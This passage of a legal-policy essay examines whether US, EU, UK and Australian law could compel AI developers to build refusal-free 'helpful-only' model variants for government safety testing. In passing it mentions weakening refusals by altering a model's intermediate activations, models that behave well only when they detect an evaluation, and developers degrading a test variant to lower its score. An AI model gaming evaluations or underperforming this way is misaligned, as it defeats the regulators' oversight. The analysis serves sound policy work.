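The dispute would then be about how large a power the government was claiming. The government could say that one test variant from one wealthy developer is a small matter that takes a few weeks of engineering at most. The developer would answer that, under the theory behind the order, the President could make a company produce anything it is capable of producing and so redesign almost any product in the economy, and that an order to remove a safety feature would be a particularly unusual way to begin. Rozenshtein concludes that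 the government's position gets harder to defend as a demand moves away from priority access to an existing product. That seems right, and an order to train a new variant would be very far from such access.

### Compared with the All Writs Act

Even so, the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act than it had against Apple under the All Writs Act. The All Writs Act fills gaps in other laws, so Orenstein could treat Congress's refusal to grant a power as a reason for judges not to create it. Congress did grant a power to compel in the Defense Production Act, and the dispute would be over how far that power extends.

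Several other obstacles from the All Writs Act cases would also disappear or shrink. The government would not need a warrant or a pending case, because the President can issue an order without going to court first. A judge reviewing the order would have no reason to apply the New York Telephone factors, so the regulator would not have to prove that it had no other way to test the model. Plum Creek won partly because no statute or regulation required it to accept the risk of an accident. A developer that had received a valid order under the Defense Production Act could not make the same argument. The government would also pay for the work, because it would be placing a contract.

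The change would strengthen Demand 6 the most. That demand, to fine-tune a variant to the regulator's specification, looked like the least defensible of the six under the All Writs Act. But defence contractors often build things to the government's design, and Rozenshtein notes that Congress designed the Defense Production Act's core powers with steel mills and tank factories in mind. If the Act allows the government to order a product that a company has never made, there seems to be little reason to exclude a product that the government designed itself.

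The government could still lose. Courts might be reluctant to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product, and the developer could also claim compelled speech. But a judge who ruled against the government would have to explain why an express power to require performance didn't cover the work. Congress had granted no such express power in the Apple cases.

The Act also puts more pressure on a company before any judge rules, because refusing to comply is a crime. Bullock expected a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. If the court took longer, the developer might have to start training the variant while it challenged the government's order. It could delete the model if it won, but a thief could already have copied the weights.

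Baker and Rozenshtein both observe that the threat alone may be enough to change a company's behaviour. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite the threat. By the time Hegseth met Amodei, other leading developers had reportedly accepted those terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

### Whether testing counts as national defence

The Title I powers apply only for purposes of national defence. Using Claude to plan military operations easily meets that condition, but a regulator who wants to test whether Claude could help someone make a biological weapon has to argue that the testing also serves national defence.

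The argument that testing AI models serves national defence is fairly good for the most serious risks. The Act defines national defence to include military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Testing whether a model can attack a power grid is closely related to the last two. NIST described CAISI's agreements with developers in May 2026 as "national security testing". The government would have an easier case if the military was about to use the model, since finding out what the model can do would be part of buying it responsibly.

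Presidents have also stretched the Act well beyond weapons. In October 2026 Trump determined that the country's capacity to produce, refine and transport petroleum was essential to national defence, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that administrations of both parties have relied on "an ever-expanding definition of national defense".

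These examples are less useful to a regulator than they appear. The petroleum decision authorised purchases and financial support, and Grabow objects to subsidies for favoured industries. A company has little reason to sue over a subsidy it wants, but one that objects to an order would sue, and a judge might then read the definition more strictly. The redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic is a better precedent because the government used compulsion to deal with a public health danger rather than a military threat.

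Some tests would have only a weak connection to national defence. Anthropic's influence-campaign test, for example, measures a danger to elections. The government might argue that a foreign state could run such a campaign, but it would be harder to justify compelling a developer to build a variant just to study domestic political manipulation.

The form of the Act causes a further difficulty, because its compulsion powers concern purchasing and supply. The government can order something, have its order filled first or decide who gets scarce supplies. A regulator would therefore have to present its test as a purchase, for example by contracting with Oakmere to make and host a helpful-only variant. That could work if the government only wanted to know what the model can do. If it planned to use the results to decide whether Oakmere could release the model, Oakmere could argue that the government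 was using a procurement law to create a licensing system that Congress had never enacted.

No court appears to have decided whether the Act covers safety testing by itself. The President's discretion would probably be enough for the government to win a case about weapons or attacks on infrastructure, at least if the order concerned an existing model. An order that combined a novel purpose with a new product would be riskier for the government, since the developer could argue that both lacked precedent.

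### From compulsion to exclusion

The courts never got to decide these questions in Anthropic's case. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote three days later that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

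The change was awkward for the government because a compulsion order would have assumed that the military needed Claude, whereas Trump now wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it". Hegseth still planned to keep using Claude during a six-month transition. A day after the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Commentators disagreed about how firmly the contract did so. If the government later tried to compel Anthropic, it would have to explain why it again needed a product it had rejected.

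The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. The outcomes depended largely on a few words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
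| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

Lin had already ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, at an earlier stage of the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. She issued her August decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), after the government had submitted the record justifying its actions. She called that record "slim" and found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion. She also issued a permanent injunction, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA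 Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, weighing the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. A court might show similar deference to a Defense Production Act order for a model that the armed forces wanted to use in a war. A civilian agency that wanted a variant for routine testing could not rely on the same deference.

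In September the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training it not to perform certain tasks. The judges thought the statute required no bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered only what the company did. The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company over the contract dispute, not its public advocacy for AI safety.

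Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive conduct, in keeping with the words around it. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

The majority's description of training could help either side in a later dispute over a test variant. The majority held that learned restrictions are part of a model's design, so a developer could argue that a model without them has a different design and that the government is ordering a new product. The government could reply that the restrictions interfere with abilities the model already has, so removing them only restores its normal functions. The majority's description would not be binding on either point, because the court was interpreting a procurement statute and did not consider whether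 the government could make Anthropic retrain Claude.

The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, noting that it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

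Excluding a developer from government contracts is a workable remedy for a dissatisfied customer but a poor one for a regulator. The Pentagon could replace Claude with another company's model. CAISI cannot learn what Claude would do without its refusals by testing another model, and excluding Anthropic would not produce a variant to test. The government could threaten exclusion to get one, but a developer with few government customers might accept the loss.

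### The Act's short renewal

When Hegseth made his threat, the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it in a stopgap funding law, which Trump signed on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). In the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the clause on the Act only changed the expiry date to 11 December. It did not alter the compulsion powers or address products that a company doesn't already make.

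Government funding and several other programmes run out on the same day. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to choose between a broad year-end package, another short extension and a mix of the two. A testing programme that depended on the Act would therefore have had secure legal authority for only a few weeks at a time, possibly less than it takes to negotiate a contract, train a variant and test it. A longer renewal would let Congress supply the clear statement that Baker found missing, or rule out such orders.

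## Laws outside AI that order companies to create tests or capabilities

Baker thought that the law should say so clearly if Congress meant to make companies supply products they don't ordinarily make. Congress has been that clear about safety tests. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order chemical companies to carry out, at their own expense, studies that nobody has done before. The Clean Air Act gives EPA a similar power over vehicle makers. Australian and British surveillance laws go further by letting ministers order a company to build a technical capability it lacks.

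### Ordering a chemical study

As passed in 1976, TSCA let EPA compel tests only by making a regulation. Congress grew impatient with the agency's slow progress, and in 2016 it let EPA order tests from particular companies without consulting them first.

Under 15 U.S.C. § 2603(a), EPA can require companies to test a chemical if it makes the findings required by either of two provisions. Under the original provision, EPA must usually find that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, that existing information is insufficient to predict its effects, and that testing is necessary to fill the gap. The provision added in 2016 is easier to satisfy because EPA must find only that it needs new information for one of several listed tasks, such as evaluating the risks of a chemical it has already classed as high priority.

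The original route also covers chemicals that companies make in large quantities and that reach many people or much of the environment, even without evidence of danger. An AI law could likewise use scale, measured by computing power. The Code requires a full regulation when EPA relies on scale, although *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, a summary on EPA's website, describes orders as available on that ground too.

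To issue an order under the newer route, EPA must write a statement of need that identifies the missing information, describes how EPA used the information reasonably available, and explains why it chose an order over a regulation or an agreement. If the test uses vertebrate animals, EPA must justify that as well. EPA must normally proceed in tiers, using simple tests or a review of existing evidence to decide whether more demanding tests are necessary. The order specifies the chemical, the test methods and the deadline. When choosing the methods, EPA must consider their relative costs and whether laboratories and staff will be available.

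The company can either run the study or send EPA existing evidence that may fill the gap. If it runs the study, it must submit a plan and wait for approval. According to EPA's *Test Orders Under TSCA Section 4* (2022), the testing should "strictly align" with the approved plan. The company is then compelled to do work to a regulator's design, as in demand 6 on Oakmere, the fictional AI developer. The company doesn't need its own laboratory. Even an importer that never handles the chemical can receive an order, and recipients can jointly appoint someone to do the work.

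The companies pay for the study, unlike the telephone company in 1977, which the FBI paid for its help. They also owe EPA a fee, which EPA (2022) put at $11,650 per order, split among the manufacturers. If they form a consortium, each member is liable for the group's failure to comply. A company whose chemical is equivalent to one already under test can ask for an exemption, but must then reimburse part of the cost. A similar exemption would seldom help OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models differ, but it could help companies that sell access to the same freely downloadable model.

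### What EPA had to prove about a bird study

In March 2022, EPA ordered seven companies to test 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in chemical production, on earthworms and birds. For the bird study, a laboratory would mix the chemical into the food of northern bobwhite quail and measure its effect on their reproduction. The Vinyl Institute, a trade group that managed the companies' consortium, told EPA it would run both studies, but it challenged the bird study in court.

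The D.C. Circuit set aside EPA's test order in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Henderson, 2024). Judge Henderson's opinion required EPA to support a test order with "substantial evidence in the record taken as a whole", a stricter standard than courts usually apply to federal agencies. She held that the record included only material that was public when EPA issued the order. EPA failed on four of the six issues she considered. Judge Henderson later wrote the dissent in Anthropic's case.

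| Issue | Did EPA prove its case? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How existing information showed a need for the test | No | EPA did not explain why results from mammals could not be applied to birds |
| Why the test needed live animals | No | EPA dismissed the alternatives in general terms |
| Whether it had worked in tiers | No | Its published review of the evidence had the same gaps |
| Why it chose an order | Yes | An order was faster, and EPA was behind schedule |
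| Whether birds were exposed to the chemical | Yes | EPA did not have to show a particular level of exposure |
| Cost and availability of laboratories | No | The cost estimate was not public, and EPA had not considered availability |

EPA lost largely because it had not published its reasons. Its internal files showed that it had considered several computer models as alternatives to the bird study, and its lawyers explained why the models were unsuitable. For example, one predicted harm to aquatic species and another predicted cancer in humans. An unpublished spreadsheet put the cost of the bird study at $288,283.

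The two rulings in EPA's favour matter as much for the wider question. Two of the three judges, without Judge Walker, agreed that EPA could choose an order because it was faster and did not have to prove toxic exposure before ordering a toxicity study. Henderson stressed that Congress had made manufacturers and processors responsible for developing information about their chemicals. Once EPA has justified an order, those companies must run the test or supply evidence that makes it unnecessary.

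The Vinyl Institute itself called the bar for reissuing the order relatively low. That seems right, since EPA could fix most of the defects by explaining itself better in public. But EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* shows no replacement order for the chemical.

An AI regulator could find it harder to publish its reasons for an order. Under a law like TSCA, it would have to explain why it could not get the information it needed from an old checkpoint or the developer's own test results. But its evidence of a danger might include classified information about weapons, or details of a flaw that attackers could exploit if they read about it. Unless an AI statute let judges consider such evidence in secret, the regulator would have to justify its order without it.

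### Companies that stopped making the chemical

EPA's first large group of orders, in January 2021, covered nine chemicals and let companies avoid the tests if they stopped making the chemical. For one of the nine, every manufacturer named in the order stopped, leaving nobody to run the tests. *EPA Publishes Additional Resources for Recipients of TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2022) describes how EPA then removed that option from later orders. EPA also announced that it would generally include companies that had made a chemical within the previous five years.

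An AI developer could similarly withdraw a model from sale when it received a test order, but a law with a look-back period could still apply to the developer. The test might also remain worthwhile, because a withdrawn model can stay on the company's servers, where someone could steal it.

EPA has rarely used its power to order tests. It lists 15 chemicals as subject to test orders since the 2016 amendments. The agency expected to issue about 14 orders a year from 2024 to 2026, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, but issued none in 2025. Its latest order, in October 2024, required Chemours, DuPont and three other companies to test a chemical used to make plastics (Chemical Processing, *EPA Issues More PFAS Test Orders for Chemours, DuPont*, 2024). The Fluorotelomer Consortium (2024), a trade association, asked a court to review that order.

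Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) says EPA is unlikely to order tests on its newest high-priority chemicals before it receives existing studies, which companies need not submit until 2027. EPA calls developing these orders "complex and resource-intensive".

The October 2024 order shows how a regulator can limit open-ended work. It starts with tests of physical properties, such as how the chemical dissolves, and makes some later health studies depend on the first results. An AI regulator could likewise start by testing the ordinary model with its filters off, and require a helpful-only variant only if refusals still prevented the tests from giving an answer. For demand 6, it could state in advance how many rounds of fine-tuning it would require.

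### Testing vehicles as people use them

The Clean Air Act places a broader testing duty on vehicle makers. Section 208 (*Information collection* in the U.S. Code) requires them to "perform tests where such testing is not otherwise reasonably available". EPA can demand any tests it reasonably needs to check compliance with the vehicle-emissions rules or otherwise carry them out, without first finding that a vehicle may be dangerous.

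The eCFR's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines*, a set of EPA regulations dating from 2005, requires manufacturers to test engines already in service. EPA chooses engine families (groups of similar engines), and the manufacturer must find vehicles that contain them, attach portable instruments, and measure emissions for at least one working day. The manufacturer normally has 18 months to finish. If it does not meet its obligations, EPA can void the certificate that allows it to sell the engines.

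The regulations limit how often EPA can demand this. It can generally select no more than a quarter of a maker's engine families in a year, though families with clear evidence of a violation don't count towards the limit. Makers can also challenge final EPA decisions in a federal appeals court. Counsel Stack's *Manufacturer in-use verification testing requirements* reproduces a similar rule for cars, which requires makers to test a specified number of vehicles already in use.

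EPA's rules for testing diesel engines give good support for requiring an AI developer to test the model it sells, but less for requiring it to build a variant without safeguards. The tested engines must be representative of those on the road and free of tampering, and makers need EPA's permission for most adjustments. The tests measure what an engine emits in ordinary use, not what it would emit with its controls removed.

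EPA's investigations of defeat devices are a closer parallel. A defeat device makes emission controls less effective in normal driving. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did this while letting the cars pass laboratory tests. The eCFR's *Prohibition of defeat devices* allows EPA to test, or require testing of, any heavy-duty vehicle or engine to look for a defeat device. A similar AI rule could require tests of whether a model behaves well only when it detects an evaluation. But like EPA's tests, these would use the product on sale rather than a variant built without safeguards.

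### Using and building capabilities in Australia

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018, which amended the Telecommunications Act 1997, allows two kinds of compulsory notice to communications providers, for investigating serious crime or protecting national security. A technical assistance notice can require a provider to give help it can already give, while a technical capability notice can require it to build a new capability so that it can help later. The Act also allows technical assistance requests, which are voluntary.

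The head of the domestic security service, ASIO, or of an eligible police or anti-corruption agency can issue an assistance notice. Only the Attorney-General can issue a capability notice, and the communications minister must approve it. The Attorney-General must normally give the provider at least 28 days to comment on a draft. The provider can then ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge, who report on whether the notice is lawful, proportionate, feasible and the least intrusive way to achieve its purpose. The Attorney-General must consider their report.

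The government cannot use either kind of notice to make a provider build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, such as encryption. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, and excludes one introduced selectively into a particular person's devices or services. Even a selective weakness is unlawful if it is likely to endanger the security of other people's information. The government also cannot use a capability notice to order a new means of decryption, or use any notice to avoid getting a warrant.

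Providers normally recover their costs. They have no general right to have a tribunal review a notice on its merits, but they can ask a court to decide whether it is lawful. The government's early annual reports recorded voluntary requests by police but no capability notices, so courts had little past practice to guide them on the Act's strongest power.

The Act covers many online services with Australian users, probably including a chatbot like Oakmere's. Switching off a filter for one investigation would resemble the help an assistance notice can require. Making a helpful-only variant would be new work, so it would fall under a capability notice. But neither notice is meant for routine safety testing, so a regulator would need a law with that purpose.

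The ban on new decryption tools also makes the Act an awkward precedent for demand 5. The ban would probably not apply directly, because a model's refusals are not encryption. But the Australian parliament authorised orders to create capabilities in general and excluded a tool whose function is to remove a protection, which is also the function of a helpful-only variant.

### Britain and Apple's encrypted backups

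Under section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance warrants and similar authorisations. Unlike the Australian law, the Act allows the notice to require the operator to remove electronic protection that the operator itself applied. The American wiretap law CALEA, by contrast, does not let law-enforcement agencies dictate a system's design.

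The minister must consult the operator first and consider the likely benefits, the number of users affected, technical feasibility and cost. The notice must be necessary and proportionate, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it. The operator can ask the minister to review the notice, a process that involves a technical advisory board and a judicial commissioner. It can also challenge the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. The operator needs permission to reveal that the notice exists, so outsiders cannot tell how often ministers use the power.

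The best-known notice became public through a leak in February 2025, when the Washington Post reported that the Home Office had ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature encrypts users' iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain. It also went to the tribunal, which in April rejected the government's attempt to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

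The US government objected because the notice could have exposed American citizens' data. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, this time limited to British users' backups.

In the San Bernardino case, Apple could argue that Congress had never authorised the order. It could not make an equivalent argument in Britain, where the statute expressly mentions removing protection. Apple responded by withdrawing the feature, much as the chemical companies had stopped making their products. This meant Apple did not have to weaken the feature for customers elsewhere, but it left British users without the protection in dispute.

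A safeguard-free variant has an advantage over the access the Home Office wanted from Apple, because a developer can keep the variant separate from the model it sells, whose refusals and filters still work. Apple would have had to change a system that protected its customers' own data. The two are more alike if someone steals the variant, since it could then harm people who had never used the developer's products.

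Section 253 would not help a British regulator get a safeguard-free model variant. It exists to ensure that companies can help carry out surveillance warrants, and the AI Security Institute's safety tests do not depend on warrants.

### Ofcom's power to require new information

The Online Safety Act 2023 is closer to safety testing. Section 100 lets Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demand information it needs for its work under the Act and make a company obtain or generate that information. Ofcom can also require remote access to watch a service's systems operate or to view the results of a test as the company performs it. Any demand must be proportionate.

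This wording avoids the doubt that arises under the FTC's section 6(b), which does not mention experiments. If Oakmere were within the Act's scope, Ofcom could plausibly require it to run its current model on a set of dangerous prompts and report the answers, even if Oakmere had never done so. As enacted, however, the Act mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. A chatbot that is none of these could fall outside it.

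Demand 5 would require a much broader reading of the wording. A regulator might argue that training a variant generates information, because weights are numbers and numbers are information. A court would probably see the variant as a new product, because Ofcom would want it for its capabilities rather than the values of its weights. The provision on tests fits better, but it is about showing how a service works, and the variant would not be part of the service.

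Ofcom can fine a company that fails to comply up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the company can appeal against the penalty to the Upper Tribunal. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering two ordinary information requests. Those requests concerned a risk assessment and revenue figures, so they did not test Ofcom's power to demand something new.

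### How far the comparison with chemical testing holds

A toxicity study does not make a chemical more dangerous. The laboratory tests a small amount of a substance that is already on the market, and EPA receives only a report. A helpful-only model can be more dangerous than the product it came from. Congress could therefore consistently favour requiring companies to conduct chemical studies and oppose requiring them to build model variants.

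The regulator could narrow that difference by ordering a test result instead of the variant itself. EPA receives the findings of a bird study and does not need the quail. An AI regulator could ask for a helpful-only variant's score on a weapons test and leave the developer to train the variant, run the test on its own servers and delete the model afterwards. The variant would then be more like laboratory equipment than something the developer has to supply.

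This arrangement would require more trust than a chemical study does. A developer whose release depends on a low score has a reason to make a poor variant, by leaving some refusals in place or damaging the model's abilities. EPA reduces a similar risk by approving the study plan and naming standard methods. Most of the tests on its list have guidelines from the OECD, an international organisation, that tell laboratories how to perform them. No comparable standard exists for making a helpful-only model, so a regulator would have to write the method itself or send staff to watch the developer make the variant.

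Deletion is also hard to verify, because an inspector who sees a developer delete a file cannot easily prove that no other copy exists. This difficulty matters less if the developer would have kept the variant anyway.

The capability laws are a closer comparison in terms of danger, because the capabilities they require can cause harm in the wrong hands. They also impose heavier controls, including ministerial and judicial approval. A legislature that wanted to authorise demand 5 could combine those approvals with TSCA's statement of need.

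Congress would also have to word the law carefully. If an AI law only required developers to "perform tests", as the Clean Air Act does, Oakmere could argue that it had to test only the model it sells. A regulator could reply that a meaningful test of capability needs a model that does not refuse. Congress could settle this by specifying the safeguard-free variant in the statute, or by letting the regulator specify it in a rule, as OSHA did with its sampling devices.

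## What AI laws and bills say about variants that do not yet exist

European regulators have a statutory right of access to AI models. In the United States, access still depends on developers' agreement, although several bills in Congress would make some of it compulsory. In both places, a duty to give access to a model may not include a duty to train a different one.

### The access clause in the EU's AI Act

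The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and puts extra duties on the most capable of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

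Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may request access through an API (the connection that customers' software uses) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons.

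These "means and tools" are ways of accessing the model under evaluation, which includes its weights but not a helpful-only variant that nobody has trained. The Commission could answer that EU courts often interpret laws in light of their purpose, and that it can't investigate a model's most dangerous abilities if the model refuses every test. But a provider that misreads the law faces a heavy fine, so a court would probably want clearer wording before making a company build a variant.

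The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It can also set technical minimums, such as how fast the model must respond. A provider may therefore have to do some engineering, but only to make an existing model available.

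Some of Oakmere's employees can presumably copy the weights and fine-tune the model, so equal access for the Commission would be a good basis for demand 4. The power to modify the "system state" might also help. That term probably covers what a running model holds in memory, such as its instructions and the intermediate results of its calculations, but not the stored weights. Researchers can sometimes weaken a model's refusals by altering those intermediate results. The Commission could then test a less guarded model without anyone training a variant, though it would need to check that the change had not damaged the model's other abilities.

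The Commission's best argument for demand 5 is based on another sentence in the regulation, which requires providers to ensure that access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". That sentence covers demands 2 and 3 fairly well, because a filter is a technical constraint on access and terms of use are another kind of constraint. The Commission might argue that a learned refusal impedes an evaluation just as much. However, the sentence concerns constraints on access, and refusals are a feature of the model itself. Even if Oakmere had to overcome the refusals, it could offer the Commission the weights to modify instead of training a variant.

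| Demand | Does EU law cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hand over the helpful-only checkpoint | Probably, if the Commission is evaluating last year's model | Oakmere's employees have access to it |
| 2. Drop the terms of use | Yes | They could impede the evaluation |
| 3. Switch off external filters | Probably | They are technical constraints on access |
| 4. Let the regulator modify a copy | Probably | The Commission can ask for the weights and for employee-level access |
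| 5. Make a helpful-only variant of the current model | Probably not | The duty is to give access to the model under evaluation |
| 6. Fine-tune a variant to the regulator's specification | Almost certainly not | As for demand 5, and the Commission would also be designing the variant |

The Commission knew about the gap before it finished the regulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supported the draft's broad access but asked that the rules expressly mention model versions from before the developer applied its safety mitigations. It argued that testing only the released version can hide what a model is able to do. The final access rules do not mention these earlier versions. A provider could cite the omission as evidence that the Commission chose not to claim the power, much as Orenstein relied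 on bills that Congress had not passed. That inference is no stronger than Orenstein's, because the Commission may have thought its general wording was enough. Even the institute's proposal might not have covered demand 5, because it left the details of access to versions without mitigations to depend on how each developer builds its models.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, said the draft gave the Commission unlimited and disproportionate access. It wanted the Commission to use APIs where possible and to treat any access to a model as a last resort. The final text keeps the long list of access types but requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

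The association also pointed out that an implementing regulation can't give the Commission powers that the AI Act doesn't. This is probably the most serious obstacle to demand 5. Even if a court read the regulation as covering new variants, a provider could argue that the regulation then went beyond Article 92, which provides only for access.

### How much work the Commission can demand

EU competition law offers some guidance on how much work an information request may require. When the Commission investigates a suspected cartel, it can require companies to provide "all necessary information". In 2011 it sent the German company HeidelbergCement a 94-page questionnaire covering transactions in twelve countries over ten years, and gave it twelve weeks to answer most of the questions. The company asked for another 18 weeks, and the Commission refused.

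HeidelbergCement argued in court, among other things, that it had no duty to "prepare, present and process" information for the Commission. Oakmere would make much the same argument against demand 5. In Chillin'Competition's *On the Commission's powers to request information (II)* (2015), a lawyer who had acted for one of the companies in these disputes wrote that he expected the case to clarify what the Commission can request.

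In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, annulled a European Commission request for information because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely for anyone to judge whether it needed the information. Mondaq's *Court of Justice invalidates European Commission request for information in cartel investigation* points out that the court therefore did not consider the company's other arguments, including the one about preparing information.

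Nils Wahl was the Advocate General in the case, a role that advises the court but does not bind its judges. In a parallel case about the same investigation, *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission*, Wahl (2015) examined the limits on the Commission's power to demand information. Agence Europe's *Commission information requests excessive* (2015) reports that he found the Commission had exceeded its powers by requiring answers in an overly restrictive format. If the Commission cannot make a cement company rearrange its data, it is hard to see how it could make a developer train a model. But the court did not rule on whether the format requirement was excessive.

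The burden alone does not make a request unlawful. In *Qualcomm v Commission* (2021), the same court dismissed Qualcomm's appeal against another information request that it considered excessive. However, the chipmaker only had to supply information about its business, not make a new product.

*EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's cement judgments* (2016), by the law firm Clifford Chance, reads the judgments as requiring a fuller explanation for a more burdensome request. Courts could well apply the same approach to the AI Act, because Article 92 also requires the Commission to state its purpose and reasons. For demand 4, the Commission would have to name the danger it was investigating and explain why testing the ordinary model with its filters off would not be enough. EPA lost the bird-study case in Washington because it had not given this kind of explanation. A good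 explanation can justify a heavy demand only if the Commission has the power to make that demand.

### "If it exists"

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring new variants, although signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it, while Meta declined, according to PPC Land.

An appendix to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the part of the Code on the most serious risks, requires signatories to give adequate access to the people who evaluate their models, including the independent external evaluators they must normally appoint. Where appropriate, this includes access to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A signatory that has no helpful-only model can satisfy this clause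 by providing its least guarded version, which may still refuse many requests.

Other parts of the appendix make it harder to avoid building a helpful-only model. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's capabilities, and the examples include fine-tuning. Their methods must at least match those of the people likely to misuse the model. If a plausible attacker could steal the weights and train the refusals away, the developer's own testers would need to do something comparable. Signatories must also provide enough engineering support to deal with "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". A developer that follows these rules closely may therefore build something close to a helpful-only model, and once it has one, the access clause applies.

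A developer could dispute this reading by pointing out that fine-tuning is only one of several examples and showing that careful prompts get around the refusals just as well. It might also argue that no likely attacker could steal its weights. But saying it has no helpful-only model would not be enough, because the developer would still have to explain how its tests matched what a determined attacker could do.

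The AI Office could ask for that explanation before it requested any access. Article 92 allows a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The Office could also use this dialogue to find out which variants the provider already has. None of this covers demand 6, because under the Code the developer decides how to fine-tune its model.

### Access by agreement in the United States

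President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 does not require developers to give the government access to their models. According to MeriTalk, the order directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models.

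A month before the order, Ball and Frazier argued in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the President probably lacked the authority to require testing. In their view, none of the powers in the Defense Production Act neatly fits compelling a developer to disclose a model. They thought developers would agree to a short test anyway, because no company would want to explain why it had skipped one if its model later helped someone carry out a cyberattack.

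That incentive is fairly strong for a test of the ordinary model, which takes the developer little effort. It is weaker for a variant that takes weeks to make, since the public would probably never learn that the government had wanted one. CAISI has received some models with reduced safeguards under its agreements, but a developer that stops supplying them breaks no law.

### Bills before Congress

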